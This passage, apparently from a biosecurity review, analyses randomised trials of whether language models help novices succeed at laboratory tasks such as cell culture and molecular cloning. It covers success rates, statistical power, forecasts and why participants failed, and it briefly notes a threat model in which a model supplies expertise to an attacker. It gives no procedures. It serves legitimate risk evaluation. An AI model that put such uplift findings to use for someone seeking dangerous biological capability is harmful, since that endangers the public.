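Only nine people completed the core sequence. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without, the success rates would have been 6.5% with models and 5.3% without, and the models would have appeared to help. The observed success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to models more than doubling them.

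Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The forecasters clearly misjudged how many novices would succeed with a model, but they may have been right about how much the model helps, because the ratio of their two figures, 2.25, is inside the interval.

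Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that a novice with model help is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks, and it therefore deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

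The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was also ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to pass each step to reach the next, so an early lead could carry through the later ones. Still, it suggests that models helped people get started, even if few of them finished.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

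The two trials point to a larger effect on answering questions than on doing laboratory work, about 3.5-fold compared with 1.4-fold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The natural explanation is that novices lack hands-on practice. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

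But the trials differ in more than hands-on work. Zhang and colleagues gave participants their questions, while participants in the laboratory trial had to work out for themselves what to ask. The laboratory results don't fit the explanation very well either. Models helped most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group with models did slightly worse only on molecular cloning, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method, a decision that a person could make entirely at a computer.

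*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It examined this decision for the group with models, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis's finding that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for this task requested the right ones had therefore wrongly suggested that nearly everyone had a good plan and then failed at the bench.

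By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people were using a wrong combination and another 4 had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the models, which often gave incorrect advice.

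If all 60 had started from a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the others would have failed later anyway.

Participants could, in principle, recognise their errors. They could repeat a task as often as they liked and have an outside company check their DNA, with results within a day. Yet nearly half of those who requested materials were still using the wrong pieces when they stopped. A novice can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but may need expertise, or a better model, to find out what.

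Both trials used models from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work in which current models gave accurate guidance for a demanding laboratory procedure. Accurate guidance would help the 31 people with an unworkable plan, but would do less for the 17 who had a workable plan and failed in the lab.

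### Practice with models and knowledge of biology

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used models more did better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Heavier use went with somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39), but the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Heavier users might be expected to do better if novices mainly lacked skill with models. But how much people use a model is a poor measure of how well they use it, because those whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help.

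All participants had four hours of training in using models before the trial, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have been the closest substitute for having a specialist watch them work. People who uploaded more images didn't do better, however. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors points out that such a trial measures the combination of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. It could therefore underestimate what more practised users would achieve, though he says it isn't yet known whether trials like this do so. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and he recommends running a new trial about every six months.

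Hong and colleagues also found no evidence that people with more biology experience gained more from the models (P = 0.27). This is the closest either trial comes to testing whether domain expertise makes a model more useful. It is a weak test because the trial excluded anyone with much experience, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale. A better test would give models to both trained biologists and novices and compare how much each group gained. In its commentary, METR calls for trials with experts but warns that they are harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

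Reasoning ability seems to have mattered more. In the internet-only group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95. In the group with models, the odds ratio was nearly the same, at 1.84, but not statistically significant. The trial showed no sign that having a model made up for weaker reasoning. Wei and colleagues' argument that the target model can supply the expertise assumes an attacker who reasons well enough to follow its answers.
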